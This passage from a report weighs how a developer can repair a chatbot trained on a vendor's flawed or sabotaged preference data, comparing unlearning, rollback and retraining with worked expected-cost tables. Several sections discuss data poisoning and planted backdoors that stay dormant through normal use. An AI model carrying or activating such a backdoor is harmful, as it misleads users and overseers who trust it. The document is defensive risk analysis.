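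| Unlearn | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | Partial and hard to predict | Comparison with a retrained model, usually a smaller one |
| Roll back | About a day with a clean version ready | Little computing, but users lose newer features | Complete if the old version has no connection to the touched data | Dated training records |
| Retrain | Weeks to months, including tests | High | Complete if the developer has found all touched and derived data | Training logs |

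Safety testing may take longer than retraining. Redoing OLMo 3's reward model and reinforcement learning would take about four days on 1,000 chips if the work divided evenly among them. A developer in a hurry should therefore prepare the tests while the model is training.

Rollback and retraining let an auditor check from the records whether S's pairs entered the model's training, which matters when someone else has to trust the repair. Unlearning starts from a model trained on those pairs, so the auditor has to judge from the model's behavior whether their influence is gone.

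The developer can also combine remedies. It might restrict drug questions on the first day, roll back to a clean version within the week if it has one, and meanwhile retrain the model.

### A choice between unlearning and retraining

Suppose the developer has no clean version and must choose between the two slower repairs. Retraining costs $3 million, including the allowance for failed attempts, and leaves a 1% chance of residual harm, meaning harm that still happens after the repair. Unlearning costs $0.3 million and leaves a 30% chance. All these figures are invented. The developer can compare the options by their expected cost:

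expected cost = cost of the repair + chance of residual harm × size of the harm

With *H* as the size of the harm in millions of dollars, the two options cost the same when:

3 + 0.01 × H = 0.3 + 0.30 × H

H = 2.7 / 0.29 ≈ 9.3

Retraining is therefore cheaper overall if the harm would exceed about $9.3 million.

| Size of the harm | Expected cost with unlearning | Expected cost with retraining |
|---|---|---|
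| $2 million | $0.9 million | $3.02 million |
| $5 million | $1.8 million | $3.05 million |
| $9.3 million | $3.09 million | $3.09 million |
| $20 million | $6.3 million | $3.2 million |
| $100 million | $30.3 million | $4 million |

The harm should include injuries to users and costs to customers, even if the developer will never pay for them. A developer that counts only the quarter of the harm it expects to bear won't choose retraining until the total harm exceeds about $37 million.

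The 1% chance of harm after retraining also depends on the forget set being complete. If missing records raised it to 20%, the threshold would rise to $27 million, and the developer might do better to spend money on tracing the data first.

### When the 30% is uncertain

Nobody can estimate the 30% with much confidence, since the evidence on unlearning comes mostly from small models and planted faults. The threshold changes a lot with the estimate:

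| Chance of residual harm after unlearning | Retraining is cheaper if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | $67.5 million |
| 10% | $30 million |
| 20% | $14.2 million |
| 30% | $9.3 million |
| 50% | $5.5 million |

Uncertainty doesn't always change the decision. If the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and the size of the harm is the same either way, the average is still 30% and the threshold remains $9.3 million. Averaging the separate thresholds for 10% and 50% would wrongly give $17.8 million.

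It does change the decision if the faults that are hardest to unlearn are also the most harmful, which is plausible when someone may have planted a backdoor. Suppose the developer thinks that carelessness and sabotage are equally likely:

| Cause | Chance of residual harm after unlearning | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 10% | $2 million |
| Sabotage | 50% | $16 million |
| Simple average | 30% | $9 million |

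The expected residual harm after unlearning should be calculated separately for each cause, because the high chance and the large harm go together. It is $0.2 million for carelessness and $8 million for sabotage, an average of $4.1 million, which brings the expected cost of unlearning to $4.4 million. Retraining has an expected cost of $3.09 million, so it is clearly better. Multiplying the average chance by the average harm would instead put the expected cost of unlearning at $3 million, making it look slightly better than retraining.

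The developer may also be able to run a test to reduce its uncertainty before it decides. Suppose the harm would be $15 million, and the chance of it occurring after unlearning is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Without more information, the developer should retrain, at an expected cost of $3.15 million. If a perfect test showed that the chance was 10%, the developer could unlearn instead, at an expected cost of $1.8 million. If it showed 50%, the developer would still retrain. The test would therefore lower the expected cost to about $2.48 million, so the developer should pay at most about $675,000 for it. A real test, such as planting and unlearning a backdoor in a small chatbot, is far from perfect and worth less.

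Unlearning can also be worth its cost as a stopgap while the developer retrains the model. If the fault causes $50,000 of harm a day and retraining takes 60 days, users suffer $3 million of harm before the retrained model is ready. An unlearned version that prevented a fifth of that harm would save users $600,000, twice the cost of unlearning. The developer should test that version for side effects before releasing it.

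### The best case for leaving the model in service

The strongest argument for leaving the model alone is that changing it is risky. In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o that was less safe than the model it replaced, even though it had looked good in most of OpenAI's tests. A chatbot that millions of people have used for months has been through far more varied use than any test can provide, and at least some of its faults are known. A retrained model may have new faults, and every customer would have to adapt to it.

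Repair may also not be worthwhile if a successor is nearly ready. Suppose a new chatbot, trained without S's pairs or anything derived from them, will replace this one in three months. Suppose also that S's workers were careless, the measured influence of their pairs is small, and no one has found a pattern in the errors. If monitoring costs $0.1 million and there is a 5% chance of $2 million in harm before the successor arrives, keeping the current model in service would cost an expected $0.2 million. Unlearning would cost $0.3 million even if it worked perfectly, and retraining might not finish much before the successor is ready.

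This argument is sound for ordinary bad labeling, and it probably applies to most vendor mistakes. It is much weaker for sabotage, because a backdoor can stay untriggered through months of normal use. With a 5% chance of $100 million in harm, the expected cost of waiting rises to $5.1 million, more than retraining would cost.

A developer that leaves the model in service should keep the model's answers out of the successor's training data and hold off on publishing the model's weights. The developer should also set a date for replacing the model and have a repair ready in case the successor fails its safety tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.
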